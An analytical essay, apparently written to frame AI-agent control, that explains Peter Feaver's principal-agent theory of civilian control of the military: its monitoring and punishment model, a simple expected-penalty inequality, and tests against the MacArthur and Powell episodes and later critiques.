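# Feaver's "Armed Servants" agency theory as a template for controlling AI agents

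## What problem was Feaver trying to solve?

In *Armed Servants*, Peter Feaver (2003), a political scientist at Duke University, examines how elected leaders in the United States control their armed forces. He treats the relationship much like one between an employer and an employee: civilians give directions and choose how closely to watch, and the military decides whether to obey based on what it expects to happen if it doesn't. The book contrasts this theory with an older one by Samuel Huntington, states it first in words and then as a formal model, and applies it to the Cold War and the 1990s. Feaver also had government experience with the subject. He worked on the National Security Council staff under President Clinton and later headed its strategic planning office from 2005 to 2007, according to Lawfare's page *Peter Feaver*. The book is about soldiers, so applying it to AI systems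 that act for a government is a further step that depends on what the theory claims about soldiers.

### The dilemma

In *The Civil-military Problematique*, published seven years before *Armed Servants*, Feaver (1996) described the problem that any theory of civilian control must address. A state needs a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only what they authorize. These demands conflict because a military that can defeat a foreign army could also defeat its own government. A coup is the obvious danger, but Blankshain's (2020) *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* lists others that Feaver had in mind: a military can drain a society of resources, pull it into wars it does not want, or resist direction and pursue its own interests.

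A coup is the least of these worries in the United States, which has seen no significant attempt since the Newburgh Conspiracy of 1783, a plot among unpaid officers of the revolutionary army. But Feaver (2015) notes in *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* that nearly every secretary of defense since 1989 has taken office believing that the military had gained too much influence under the previous secretary. A theory that explains only why generals do not seize power does little to explain that complaint.

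The secretaries have a more ordinary worry. The historian Richard Kohn, whom Blankshain quotes, describes how officers can get their way without breaking any law. They can frame the options so that only one looks sensible, predict bad consequences for the others, leak to the press, or go to friends in Congress. They can also carry out a decision in a way that defeats its purpose. Feaver aimed his theory at this everyday contest over budgets, strategy and the use of force.

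### Two older answers

Huntington's answer, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), was professionalism. Officers have specialized expertise, a responsibility to the society they protect, and a shared professional identity with its own standards of entry. Huntington recommended a bargain he called objective civilian control. Civilians make the basic decisions on foreign and military policy but leave some decisions to officers, mostly those about weapons, operations and tactics. In return, the officers obey and stay out of politics. Huntington expected the military to be politically weak because it had no part in politics, and to fight better because it was free of political meddling.

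Under this bargain, officers must carry out even a decision that "runs violently counter" to their military judgment, yet many of them like it. In a 2021 article for senior leaders, now part of National Defense University's *Civil-Military Module Discussion Questions*, Feaver and Kohn report that American military schools still teach Huntington's view as the normal theory. They repeat a journalist's summary of it, in which civilians choose the destination and "leave the driving to us".

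The sociologist Morris Janowitz doubted that the civilian and military spheres could stay so separate. In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), he argued that war and peace were becoming harder to tell apart and that armies were becoming "constabulary forces" rather than the war-fighting armies of the past. Officers in such a force need to be politically aware and to absorb many of the values of the society around them. Huntington wanted society to adjust to the military instead. He predicted that liberal America would have to become more conservative to survive the Cold War, but that forecast was wrong.

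Feaver objected that this disagreement, though large, does not address the main question, which is how civilians control the military "on a day-to-day basis". On that question, he wrote, the school of Janowitz is no significant alternative to Huntington. Both theories rely on officers submitting voluntarily. Huntington's officers submit because civilians leave them alone in their own field, and Janowitz's submit because they share civilian values. Neither theory helps a secretary of defense decide what to do when a general's cost estimate looks inflated.

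*Agency Theory*, an article on whether Feaver's model suits African democracies, adds a logical concern about Huntington's theory. Huntington defines objective control in terms of professionalism, and he describes a highly professional officer corps as one that stands ready to obey any legitimate civilian government. By that description, an officer corps that disobeys was never fully professional, so disobedience cannot count as evidence against the theory. The article suggests that this problem could be avoided if officers obey because they get autonomy in exchange. But that explanation relies on incentives, which makes it close to Feaver's own theory.

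The bargain also has a practical problem. It needs a stable border between civilian and military business, and Feaver thinks new weapons and doctrines have muddled the old one, a point he first argued in a book on the control of nuclear weapons. Civilians decide where the border lies, and their decision in one crisis does not bind them in the next. Deciding what to delegate is therefore part of exercising control, and officers who treat the border as a standing agreement will repeatedly think, mistakenly, that civilians have violated it.

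Feaver still kept a place for professionalism. In his theory, officers' sense of honor is one of several influences on what they want.

### The car owner and the mechanic

Economists already had a framework for situations like this, called the principal-agent problem. *Agency Theory* illustrates it with a car repair. The owner of a broken-down car is the principal, the party that delegates a task and has the right to direct it. The mechanic is the agent, the party that carries it out. The mechanic knows far more about engines than the owner does and earns more from an expensive repair than from a cheap one.

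Suppose the mechanic recommends a new part. The owner is not in the workshop and cannot see whether the mechanic fitted it or only cleaned the old one. Conduct by the agent that the principal cannot observe is called hidden action. It creates moral hazard, the agent's temptation to serve its own interests at the principal's expense because the principal will probably not find out. The mechanic's expertise adds to the problem, since even an owner who watched the whole repair might not know whether the car needed it.

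When the president asks a general how many troops an intervention would take, the general is in the mechanic's position. A high number may be the honest answer, but it would look the same to the president if the general were trying to discourage a mission the military dislikes, or to obtain overwhelming force and so reduce the risk to the soldiers.

In Feaver's theory, an agent works when it does what the principal wants, in the way the principal wants it, and shirks when it pursues its own preferences instead. A military can therefore be very active and still shirk, if it is pursuing goals that civilians did not set. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* counts open disobedience as the most obvious form of shirking and also includes foot-dragging and leaks meant to undercut a policy.

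Before the repair, the owner also has to pick a mechanic, and every mechanic has a reason to look honest. Economists call this problem adverse selection. A government rarely gets to choose between militaries, so civilians face the problem when they decide which officers to promote. Feaver thought it at least plausible that the sort of personality that does well in battle makes a difficult subordinate.

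Feaver acknowledged that the analogy is loose in other places too. A mechanic has no stake in where the customer drives, but officers care a great deal about the policy they carry out because it may kill them. Their readiness to die for the country also gives them a moral standing that mechanics lack, which strengthens their position when they resist. Economists had also tended to assume that a principal who catches an agent shirking will punish it. Feaver thought this assumption too optimistic for governments dealing with generals, and dropping it is his main change to the framework.

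### The right to be wrong

Under the framework so far, agents might depart from their instructions, but nothing implies that this is bad. A mechanic who notices worn brakes during an oil change and quietly fixes them has departed from instructions, and many owners would be grateful. We still need a reason why a general who knows better than the president should not do the same.

Feaver's answer is that "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong." Feaver and Kohn trace civilian leaders' authority to the electorate, "the ultimate principal", which chooses them and can remove them, rather than to superior wisdom. Voters delegate to a government, and the government delegates the use of force to the military. An officer who overrides a president's lawful decision undermines that delegation, however good the officer's reasons.

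The right covers more than the final decision. Feaver and Kohn hold that civilians are entitled to hear workable versions of the course they prefer, even if the military is sure it is a mistake, and that officers who hide or omit options damage the process. They are also suspicious of the phrase "best military advice", which civilians can hear as a threat. In 2006 some distinguished officers advised President Bush to send more troops to Iraq and others advised against it. Feaver and Kohn ask which of them was giving the best military advice.

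Feaver concludes that officers should advise against foolish adventures, strenuously if necessary, and then carry out the order faithfully, because even "foolish working" serves the republic better than "enlightened shirking". The argument is about who gets to decide, so it holds even if generals have better judgment than politicians. When officers faithfully carry out a foolish order, voters can see who gave it and vote that person out. When officers quietly substitute something wiser, the result may be better, but people nobody elected have made the decision, and voters may never learn of it.

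The argument holds only if the country can survive the mistake and the voters still have a working way to correct it. It also gives little comfort to people outside the electorate, such as the victims of an unjust war. *Fighting Unjust Wars* (2025), a philosophy article on the duty to obey mistaken orders, takes as its clearest case a legitimate government that in good faith orders its soldiers into such a war.

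In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) looks back on his 1996 article and judges that he was "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice". He still calls the right to be wrong the principal norm for democracies, but he now stresses the strain it puts on military professionalism and the importance of norms that build trust between civilians and the military.

### Must officers obey every lawful order?

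Feaver's critics and defenders agree that service members must refuse plainly unlawful orders, as American military law requires. They disagree about orders that are lawful, or look lawful at the time, but are still terrible. Milburn (2019), in *When Not to Obey Orders*, argues that an officer's oath, ethics and duty to subordinates may sometimes require disobeying a legal order. Maurer (2025), in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, describes the legal confusion that follows when a commander defies an apparently lawful order to use force in ways that threaten civil liberties at home.

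The fullest recent version of the dispute ran in the online publication Lawfare in 2025. It began in May with an article by Graham Parsons, a philosopher who was then resigning from the US Military Academy at West Point. Parsons argued that a politically neutral military must sometimes disobey. He criticized Feaver by name for overlooking that the military can threaten society while under civilian command, as well as by escaping it.

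Parsons gives his best example in the follow-up, *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too* (2025). On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to seize the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. According to prosecutors, Yoon ordered them to break in and to open fire if necessary. The declaration did not meet all the legal requirements, but ordinary soldiers could not have known that that night. Parsons concludes that a rule of obeying every order that isn't patently illegal would have required them to continue the assault. Many of them retreated instead, some bowing in apology to the legislators, and Parsons thinks they were obligated to refuse.

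Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute had already replied to the May article. In *Avoiding Praetorianism in Civil-Military Relations*, Schake (2025) doubts that anyone in the American military is qualified to judge which lawful orders corrode democracy. Schake argues that an officer who finds a lawful order intolerable may resign, but that stopping a dangerous one is the job of the courts and Congress, which can make it unlawful. Schake thinks a military that believes it knows better than its civilian superiors what society needs is moving toward praetorianism, in which soldiers control politics.

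In *The Dangerous Appeal of Military Insubordination*, Jason Smith (2025) of the National War College asks where disobedience would stop, and whether generals should have refused to invade Iraq because they disagreed with preemptive war. He finds no limiting principle in Parsons's argument and points to Turkey, Egypt and Thailand, where officers who claimed to be rescuing democracy or restoring order ended up weakening it. Parsons concedes that the line is hard to draw and that people could misuse permission to disobey, with possibly catastrophic results. He replies that total obedience also carries a catastrophic risk, and that his critics never address it.

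Smith did address it in December, in *Military Neutrality Is Fidelity* (2025), where he considers troops ordered to enter the US Capitol. He recommends "structured dissent", in which they seek legal advice, ask for the order in writing, take the matter up the chain of command and to the courts, and meanwhile secure the area so that legislators can still meet. This is a sensible answer, but it concedes more than Smith admits, because soldiers who protect a legislature's ability to meet, after a president has sent them to stop it from meeting, are not carrying out the president's order.

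Schake and Smith seem to me to have the stronger argument about most lawful orders, because disagreement about policy is constant and generals who could veto orders would do so constantly. A case like South Korea's is different, and Feaver's own premise helps explain why. If the electorate is the ultimate principal, then a president who uses troops to shut down its legislature is an agent turning on his principal, and the voters may lose the means of correcting the mistake. Someone in the military still has to judge that this is happening, and Schake does not trust officers to make that judgment.

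How a soldier refuses also matters in principal-agent terms. In September Parsons limited disobedience to passive refusal by people who willingly accept punishment. The May article, as Smith quotes it, had also mentioned "slow rolling" an order, or deliberately delaying it. Civilians know about an open refusal and can punish it, but they may not notice a quiet delay and so may be unable to punish it.

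## How does the model predict whether the military will obey?

In Feaver's model, whether officers obey or shirk depends on how likely civilians are to notice shirking, how likely civilians are to punish it once they notice, and how strongly the officers prefer their own course. Shirking includes both openly refusing an order and quietly delaying it, and obedience involves more than carrying out orders.

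### Working and shirking

Civilians want protection from foreign enemies, and they also want to keep political control over the people who protect them. Feaver calls these the functional goal and the relational goal and, according to *Agency Theory*, divides each into three parts. Civilians achieve the functional goal when the military:

- does what they asked, and in the way they asked if they expressed a view on that;
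- does it to the fullest extent of its duty;
- is competent to do it, by some reasonable standard.

They achieve the relational goal when:

- civilians make the key policy decisions, in substance as well as in name;
- civilians decide which decisions to make themselves and which to leave to the military;
- the military avoids behavior that would undermine civilian supremacy in the long run, even while it carries out its orders.

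Slow-walking an order fails the test of fullest effort. An officer can leak and still carry out every operational order, but leaking undermines the relational goal. Sulmasy and Yoo (2007) recount in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military* that when President Clinton proposed to end the ban on openly gay service members, the military lobbied Congress and word of mass resignations leaked to the press. A leak like that makes it harder for civilians to make a decision that belongs to them.

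When the military inflates a cost estimate, civilians make the decision only in name, because the false estimate largely determines it. Officers may do this even when they are not trying to avoid the mission. Alves Pimenta (2023), in *How Do We Watch the Watchers?*, points out that a deployment brings in money, so the military may overstate the soldiers, ammunition and time it needs and spend the surplus on its own projects.

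Shirking can also mean working hard at something other than what civilians ordered. Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, gives an example from the early Cold War, when civilians and commanders worried about a Soviet advance across Europe. The Air Force was told to plan a bombing campaign that would slow such an advance. It drew up plans to bomb targets inside the Soviet Union instead, because it preferred that kind of bombing. Wood starts from Gordon Tullock's theory of bureaucracy rather than from Feaver, but the case fits Feaver's definition of shirking.

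Competence differs from the other items on the list because an incompetent army may be trying its best. But civilians often see only the bad result and have to guess whether shirking, incompetence or bad luck caused it.

### What the military wants

Feaver assumes that the military has three kinds of preference. It cares about policy outcomes, and especially wants policies that do not risk soldiers' lives needlessly and that give it overwhelming superiority in battle. It also cares about honor, and it wants autonomy, which mostly means less civilian interference.

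Huntington's professionalism enters the model through honor. An officer who thinks it dishonorable to defy civilians gains less by shirking, so honor narrows the preference gap, the amount the military would gain by doing things its own way. A narrow gap makes obedience easier to obtain but doesn't guarantee it, because a strong enough dislike of a policy can outweigh the officer's sense of honor.

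Civilians can use the military's desire for autonomy as an incentive, offering lighter oversight if it works and threatening closer oversight if it shirks. This depends on the military wanting to be left alone, which is usually a safe assumption. *More Isn't Always Better* (Harnly, 2024) examined three policy disputes involving the Air Force and found an instance in which the service preferred less autonomy in carrying out a policy. Lighter oversight would have been a poor reward in that case.

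### The order of play

Civilians move first and choose between intrusive monitoring, which is close and burdensome, and non-intrusive monitoring, which leaves the military more alone. The military then works or shirks. If it shirks, civilians may detect it, and if they do, they may punish it. According to the Ashbrook Center essay on Rumsfeld, the more burdensome monitoring is, the less intrusive civilians will tend to make it, and so the less shirking they will catch.

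Most of this is ordinary economics. In CORE Econ's *The labor discipline model*, a textbook version of the game, an employer sets a worker's wage, the effort required and the level of monitoring. The worker then decides whether to work or shirk. A worker who shirks keeps the full wage if nobody notices and automatically loses the job if somebody does.

Feaver separates the chance that civilians detect shirking from the chance that they punish it once detected, because a general who expects no punishment will shirk in plain view. His theory calls the military's estimate of the second chance the expectation of punishment.

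Wood offers several reasons why civilians would hold back from punishing the military. The public thinks well of the military, so a fight with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, uses up political capital, and this has ended several presidential attempts to reform the Pentagon. The chiefs' experience makes them hard to replace. They also answer to both Congress and the president, and one principal may reward what the other would like to punish.

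Feaver assumes that the military accepts the civilians' right to punish it. In some countries, attempts to discipline officers have set off coups, and he doubts that his model applies there without changes. For the United States, he takes it for granted that civilians can punish the military and asks whether they will. Bessner and Lorber (2012) took up that question in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, using two cases of clear insubordination, by Douglas MacArthur under President Truman and Colin Powell under President Clinton.

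### How civilians watch

*Agency Theory* lists six forms of monitoring from the book, not all of which are monitoring in the everyday sense:

- Civilians can delegate less in the first place, for instance by drawing up operational plans or rules of engagement themselves.
- They can build incentives into the relationship. Soldiers have no profits to share, so the usual incentive is autonomy.
- They can screen and select the people who join and rise in the force.
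- They can rely on "fire alarms", outsiders with their own reasons to watch the military. Journalists and think tanks do this, and so do rival services and draftees.
- They can send out "police patrols", meaning regular audits, inspections, required reports and hearings.
- They can take back authority that they had delegated, wholly or in part, which is the most intrusive step.

How much shirking civilians detect also depends on the task. A Chief of Staff of the Army oversees more than 450,000 active-duty soldiers, and Wood uses a calculation from Tullock to show how orders can get lost in a large hierarchy. If there are ten levels and people at each level obey 90 percent of the time, an order from the top reaches the bottom about 35 percent of the time. A president who sees an order go wrong can't easily tell whether the chief shirked or the order got lost on the way down.

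The wording of the order matters too. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Harnly (2021) judges how much room the military will have in carrying out a policy by how specific and enforceable it is, how soon it takes effect and how long it will last. For example, if an order has no deadline, civilians will find it hard to show that anyone has delayed it.

Rivals can help monitor the military because they understand its work. Alves Pimenta proposes treating the civilian staff of a defense ministry as a second agent that competes with the military and reports on it. Feaver had treated these officials as an extension of the principal. The arrangement fails if the two agents collude. It also fails if the principal learns that the military disobeyed but punishes nobody, because the military then has no reason to change.

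### How civilians punish

*Agency Theory* lists Feaver's five categories of punishment. The first is intrusive monitoring, which officers dislike. The second is cutting budgets or withdrawing privileges, a fitting punishment for a service that has exaggerated its needs to get money. Third, civilians can force officers out or make them retire at a lower rank, which leaves them with less money. Fourth, military courts can dismiss or imprison them. The fifth is extralegal action, which ranges from a private rebuke to Stalin's purges of the 1930s. Feaver considered including defeat in war but decided that war was too rare.

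American law makes it easier for a president to remove officers from their posts than to impose the harsher penalty of dismissing them from the service. Maurer (2026) explains in *Defining the Civil-Military Relations Norm in American National Security Law and Practice* that a president may remove officers at will but may dismiss them on his own authority only in time of war.

### A simplified condition

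Chapter 4 of *Armed Servants* turns the theory into a formal model. It is not heavy mathematics, and in the preface Feaver thanks colleagues for teaching him "the limits and utility of even very basic formal methods". A simple inequality expresses the military's side of the game. The military works when

d × g × P ≥ G

Here d is the chance that civilians detect shirking, g is the chance that they punish it if they detect it, P is how much the punishment would hurt the military, and G is the preference gap. The left side is the expected penalty for shirking.

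This inequality simplifies the book's model. It covers only the military's response, while Feaver's game also includes the civilians' choice of monitoring. It also assumes that the military weighs risks by their average loss and plays only once, so it ignores how one punishment can change what officers expect next time.

Suppose the penalty for shirking (P) is 10 and the military's gain from shirking (G) is 3, in arbitrary units, and civilians punish the shirking they detect with probability 0.5 (g). They have a 0.9 chance of detecting shirking if they watch closely and a 0.4 chance if they don't. The expected penalty is 4.5 under close monitoring and 2 under light monitoring. Since the military gains 3 by shirking, it works only when civilians watch closely.

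If the gap shrinks to 1, the military works either way, because even the lower penalty of 2 is more than it would gain by shirking. Huntington hoped professionalism would produce this situation.

If the gap returns to 3 and g drops to 0.2, the expected penalty falls to 1.8 under close monitoring and 0.8 under light monitoring, so the military shirks in both cases. Better monitoring can't fix this, because the expected penalty would be only 2 even if civilians detected all shirking. To get obedience, they would have to punish more often, punish more severely or ask for something that the military dislikes less.

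Punishing more often helps only if the punishment follows from shirking. In February 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth removed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the head of the Navy and several other senior officers. According to Maurer, he removed them because they were holdovers from the previous administration with public positions on diversity, and he cited no wartime failure or personal misconduct. Officers who think they may lose their posts whatever they do have less to lose by shirking. If an officer in the first example sees a 0.4 chance of being removed regardless of conduct, the expected penalty for shirking under close monitoring drops from 4.5 to 2.7, which is no longer enough to make the officer work.

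### When is close monitoring worth paying for?

Civilians also have to decide how closely to monitor. In the first example, the military works only under close monitoring. Suppose working is worth 5 more to civilians than shirking. If the burden of close monitoring is 2 greater than that of light monitoring, civilians gain 3 by monitoring closely, and the military works. If the burden is 6 greater, they would lose 1, so they do better to monitor lightly and accept the shirking.

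With a gap of 1, civilians have no reason to monitor closely, since the military works without it. That makes three combinations of monitoring and obedience. The fourth, in which civilians monitor closely and the military shirks anyway, is harder to explain, because civilians seem to have no reason to keep up monitoring that doesn't work.

Closer oversight does not seem to guarantee obedience. Wood describes decades of reform that gave civilian leaders more offices, staff and legal controls to oversee the Joint Chiefs, who still pursued the interests of their own services.

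When monitoring is easy, the expectation of punishment is low and the preference gap is wide, Feaver's model predicts that civilians will monitor the military and the military will shirk anyway. The low expectation of punishment and the wide gap explain the shirking. The ease of monitoring helps to explain why civilians monitor, but they must also gain something from it.

Close monitoring can give civilians useful knowledge. Suppose officers leak a plan. Civilians can't undo the leak, so the officers keep what they gained, but civilians who learn where it came from can stop sharing plans with that office. If each discovery is worth 5 to civilians and close monitoring raises the chance of discovery from 0.4 to 0.9, then close monitoring is worth 2.5 on average. Even when they know the military will shirk, civilians will therefore monitor closely if the burden of doing so is 2, but not if it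 is 6. Adding this value to the first example doesn't change the civilians' choices there.

| Preference gap (G) | Expectation of punishment (g) | Extra cost of close monitoring | Civilians | Military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | Watch closely | Works |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | Watch lightly | Shirks |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 or 6 | Watch lightly | Works |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2 | Watch closely | Shirks |

Two other explanations also fit the theory. Feaver counts intrusive monitoring as a punishment, so civilians who dare not fire a popular general may tighten oversight because it is the only penalty they can risk imposing. Civilians may also misjudge how the military sees them. If they believe that g is 0.5 while officers believe it is 0.2, civilians will monitor closely and expect obedience, but the officers will shirk.

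The inequality also implies that more detection can only help civilians, which may be too simple. Cowen and Glazer (1996) showed that under some conditions agents shirk more when the principal is better informed. Coletta and Feaver (2006) argue in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* that as new technology lets civilians watch operations more closely and officers see their autonomy disappearing, the two sides should bargain more over how many resources the president commits to a crisis.

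That would move part of the contest to the period before the decision, when officers give advice. Technology that lets civilians track every unit is much less useful for judging whether officers' estimates are honest.

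## Does American history bear the theory out?

Feaver's first evidence is the Cold War, whose course Huntington had misjudged. Huntington reasoned in 1957 that a liberal country can get through an ordinary war by setting its liberal values aside until the war ends. The Cold War had no end in sight, so he concluded that American security required "a shift in basic American values from liberalism to conservatism". He thought only a conservative public would let officers remain professional while holding the power that the long conflict was giving them.

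The shift never happened. As evidence, according to *Agency Theory*, Feaver cites the civil rights movement, the expansion of New Deal welfare programs and the growth of court-protected rights. The country did not adopt objective control either. Mackubin Owens of the Naval War College reports in the Ashbrook Center essay that Feaver found the officer corps became more political and civilians habitually intruded on matters Huntington had reserved for soldiers. By Huntington's reasoning, the country should have been in serious trouble, yet it prevailed. Feaver calls this Huntington's Cold War puzzle.

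The puzzle is evidence against Huntington but not yet for Feaver, who still has to explain why officers obeyed civilians who would not leave them alone. His answer is that officers thought they were fairly likely to be punished if they disobeyed. Civilians and officers wanted quite different things during the Cold War, but close monitoring was fairly easy. So civilians monitored intrusively, and the military mostly did what they wanted.

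### Comparing two periods

Feaver compares the Cold War with the decade that followed it. For each period, he asks whether civilians monitored intrusively and whether the military worked or shirked. He then asks whether his model would predict that combination, given the cost of monitoring, the expectation of punishment and the preference gap. Light monitoring with obedience would have fit Huntington's theory. The evidence would have counted against Feaver's theory if officers had shirked even though they expected punishment and wanted roughly what civilians wanted, or if they had obeyed despite a wide preference gap and no fear of punishment.

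In the 1990s, Feaver again finds intrusive monitoring, but this time officers shirked. Monitoring had become even easier, so civilians kept it up. The gap between civilian and military preferences had widened further, and officers had less reason to expect punishment. Owens attributes the weaker threat of punishment to several causes. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 had created a powerful chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the post was held by Colin Powell, a popular general with good political instincts. President Clinton had an uneasy relationship with the military, and Congress and the executive branch disagreed about security policy. Feaver devotes a separate chapter to decisions on the use of force in these years, where officers could dislike a policy because it might kill their soldiers.

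The explanation is coherent, but too many things changed at once. In the worked example from the previous section, close monitoring produced an expected penalty of 4.5 against a gap of 3, so the military worked. Widening the gap to 5 would be enough to make it shirk. So would lowering the chance of punishment from 0.5 to 0.3, which reduces the expected penalty to 2.7. If both changed in the 1990s, we can't tell from that decade which mattered more, or whether one would have been enough. Easier monitoring should, if anything, have reduced shirking, since civilians were more likely to notice it.

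### MacArthur under Truman

Feaver traces the Cold War expectation of punishment largely to President Truman's firing of General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the American-led United Nations forces in the Korean War. After China entered the war in late 1950, Truman wanted to confine the fighting to Korea, while MacArthur wanted to extend it to China. In December Truman ordered commanders to clear public statements on foreign policy with Washington.

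MacArthur did not comply. In March 1951, while Truman was preparing to offer talks, MacArthur issued his own statement threatening China with a wider war, which wrecked the offer. In early April the Republican leader in the House of Representatives read aloud a letter in which MacArthur backed the use of Chinese Nationalist troops and wrote that there was no substitute for victory. Truman removed him on April 11.

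Monitoring hardly mattered here, because MacArthur shirked in public. The important question was whether Truman would punish him, and MacArthur had reason to think he was safe, since he was a war hero and Truman was unpopular. Owens reports Feaver's view that the firing shaped what officers expected for the rest of the Cold War. The reasoning is that if a president that weak could fire a general that famous, no other officer could count on being spared. But this is a claim about what officers believed over nearly forty years, and the good behavior it explains can't also prove that they believed it.

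There is also some doubt about how much MacArthur was calculating. Maurer (2021), in *Paved with Good Intentions*, discusses him alongside two later commanders, Joseph Votel and William Fallon. Maurer argues that public actors are not necessarily rational, and that considering their state of mind supplements rather than replaces other explanations of why a norm was broken. A general convinced that he is saving his country may not carefully weigh the odds of being dismissed.

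### Powell under Clinton

Clinton promised during the 1992 campaign to end the ban on openly gay service members. Powell had already opposed the change in public, and in January 1993 he and the other chiefs took their objections to Clinton at the White House. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, also opposed it. Along with the lobbying and the rumors of mass resignations described earlier, this opposition quickly made the plan politically damaging for Clinton. He put off the decision for six months and then settled for "don't ask, don't tell", which let gay people serve if they kept their sexuality secret. Congress wrote a version of it into law that autumn.

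Powell finished his term as chairman in September 1993. Clinton gave him the Presidential Medal of Freedom.

Bessner and Lorber treat both episodes as clear cases of insubordination, but the label fits MacArthur better than Powell. A chairman is supposed to give unwelcome advice, and Powell never defied an order, because Clinton never gave the one he had promised. Powell's conduct can still count as shirking under Feaver's definition. The relational goal requires civilians to make the important decisions in substance, and officers who make an option too difficult for civilians to choose have partly made the decision themselves. But Congress is also civilian, and many of its members agreed with Powell.

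Bessner and Lorber conclude from the two cases that civilian leaders punish only when the issue matters a great deal to them and they have support within the military for punishing the offender. Truman met both conditions. He feared a much larger war, and the Joint Chiefs agreed that MacArthur should go. Clinton had run mainly on the economy, and the officers whose backing he would have needed were the ones resisting him. Popularity explains the contrast less well, because Truman was less popular than Clinton.

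Payne (2023) helps explain why support inside the military matters. Presidents have the authority to overrule or dismiss generals, but doing so carries serious political risks, and officers can increase those risks by appealing to the public or obstructing the policy. When other senior officers endorse a dismissal, the president's opponents have a much harder time presenting it as an attack on the military. Since Bessner and Lorber derived their conditions from these same two cases, only other cases can test them. One candidate would be President Obama's removal of General Stanley McChrystal after a *Rolling Stone* article about the disparaging talk in his command. Blankshain lists the removal among the best-known episodes in the field.

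The second condition also exposes a simplification in Feaver's model. He treats the military as a single player that estimates its chance of punishment, but that chance seems to depend partly on what other officers do.

### Did the coding fit the answer?

Feaver knew how both periods had turned out before he categorized them, which makes it easy to find a wide gap wherever there was a quarrel. He also served on the civilian side during part of the decade in which he found shirking. He writes in his preface that his work on defense policy at the National Security Council in 1993 and 1994 shaped the project early on. He was a Navy Reserve officer too, which may have partly balanced that influence.

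Feaver has a partial defense. To show that objective control did not appear in the Cold War, he used indicators that Huntington himself had called critical. Some of the book's research came from a separate project on the gap between the military and American society, so he had evidence about preferences from outside the disputes he wanted to explain.

The coding of monitoring is shakier. Owens first reports Feaver's finding that civilians monitored intrusively in the 1990s, but a few paragraphs later describes "practically no civilian oversight" in the Clinton years. If the second description is right, the decade combined light monitoring with shirking. Feaver's model can explain that, but so can almost any theory of delegation, and the more surprising combination he set out to explain, intrusive monitoring with shirking, would disappear. Informed observers evidently disagree about what counts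 as close oversight, perhaps because a White House may demand many reports and still not dare to act on them.

The Cold War military wasn't especially docile either. Wood recounts that when the Truman administration canceled the aircraft carrier *United States* in 1949, admirals attacked the decision in congressional hearings and leaked information about Air Force purchases to newspapers. Feaver's account can accommodate this episode because it came before MacArthur's firing. It is harder to explain a later case, in which the Air Force agreed with the Army to support ground troops with its aircraft, then neglected the job in favor of strategic bombing. Feaver and Kohn themselves trace new defense secretaries' worry about military influence back to James Forrestal, the first to hold the post. The change after 1989 therefore looks more like a difference of degree than a switch from working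 to shirking, the model's two labels.

Events after the book are a somewhat fairer test, because Feaver could not have fitted his account to them. In July 2003, Owens applied the theory to Donald Rumsfeld, an assertive secretary of defense who faced a stream of hostile leaks. Owens blamed habits that officers had picked up under Clinton and expected the leaks to go on for some time. Expectations may well change slowly, but unless the theory specifies how slowly, a critic can't use continued shirking under a strict secretary as evidence against it. Swain's *About Face* uses the same principal-agent approach to argue that the military is more likely to shirk under Republican presidents than under Democratic ones. That is hard to reconcile with an account that relies so heavily on Clinton's weakness.

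### Four services and their rivalries

Jeffrey Donnithorne, an Air Force colonel, objects to treating the military as one agent. In *Principled Agents* (2017) and the book *Four Guardians* (2018), he argues that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each interpret ambiguous policies through their own culture. He calls them principled agents because they act on beliefs about their proper role, not only out of self-interest.

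Donnithorne has two further complaints. The first is that Feaver does not separate the stage when officers give advice from the stage when they carry out a decision. According to Donnithorne, the two sides are already bargaining during the advice stage over "implementation slack", meaning how much freedom officers will have in carrying out the decision. A service might accept a policy it dislikes in return for lighter supervision. The second complaint is that Feaver asks only whether the military complies, when a policy may be so vague, inconsistent or unworkable that no agent could comply with it fully, and it seems unfair to call an officer a shirker for failing to do so.

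Feaver's theory can account for some of this. It can treat service culture, like honor, as another influence on preferences. It already counts inflated estimates that officers give at the advice stage as shirking, and it judges competence by a standard of reasonableness. Coletta and Feaver later put more emphasis on bargaining. But each added influence on preferences makes it easier to explain any behavior after the fact.

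Jim Golby, an Army strategist, welcomes the idea of implementation slack in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians* but considers Donnithorne's two case studies more illustrations than tests of his theory. They cover the creation of a rapid deployment force for the Middle East and the passage of the Goldwater-Nichols Act. Both concern the creation of joint organizations, an issue on which the services were bound to differ, and neither covers the period after 1986, when the act had sharply reduced the services' power. Golby also rejects Donnithorne's assumption that American officers only ask how to comply. Senior officers sometimes want to avoid a mission, and a service's principles may be bad.

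Wood thinks civilians can use the rivalry between services. In his view, added oversight has worked poorly because the services do different jobs and civilians have nothing to compare them with. During the Second World War, President Roosevelt discovered how weak his chiefs' staff work was only when he saw the better-supported plans of their British counterparts.

When two services can do the same job, each has to worry about losing it. The Air Force had avoided planning strikes against a Soviet advance, but it relented in 1951 for fear that the Army and Navy would build their own tactical nuclear forces. Wood's evidence points to this competition, rather than Truman's firing of MacArthur that year, as the reason. Similarly, after the Air Force neglected support for ground troops, the Army developed attack helicopters, and the Air Force responded by building the A-10 for that role.

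Wood builds on Tullock and does not discuss Feaver, but their arguments are partly compatible. Feaver counts rival services among the "fire alarms" that alert civilians to shirking. Wood adds that losing a mission to a rival can itself be a penalty, even if no one is fired. He concedes, though, that competition may just drive up the defense budget unless civilians move money away from services that perform badly. Civilians therefore still have to be willing to penalize a service, which was Feaver's concern.

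### Congress and the president

Feaver knew that the American military answers to both Congress and the president, but he modeled them as one principal to keep the game simple. The political scientist Deborah Avant had argued that an agent gains freedom when its principals disagree, because it can play one against the other. Powell's success fits that idea. Harnly tested the idea on three disputes that divided the two branches and found that it did not hold reliably.

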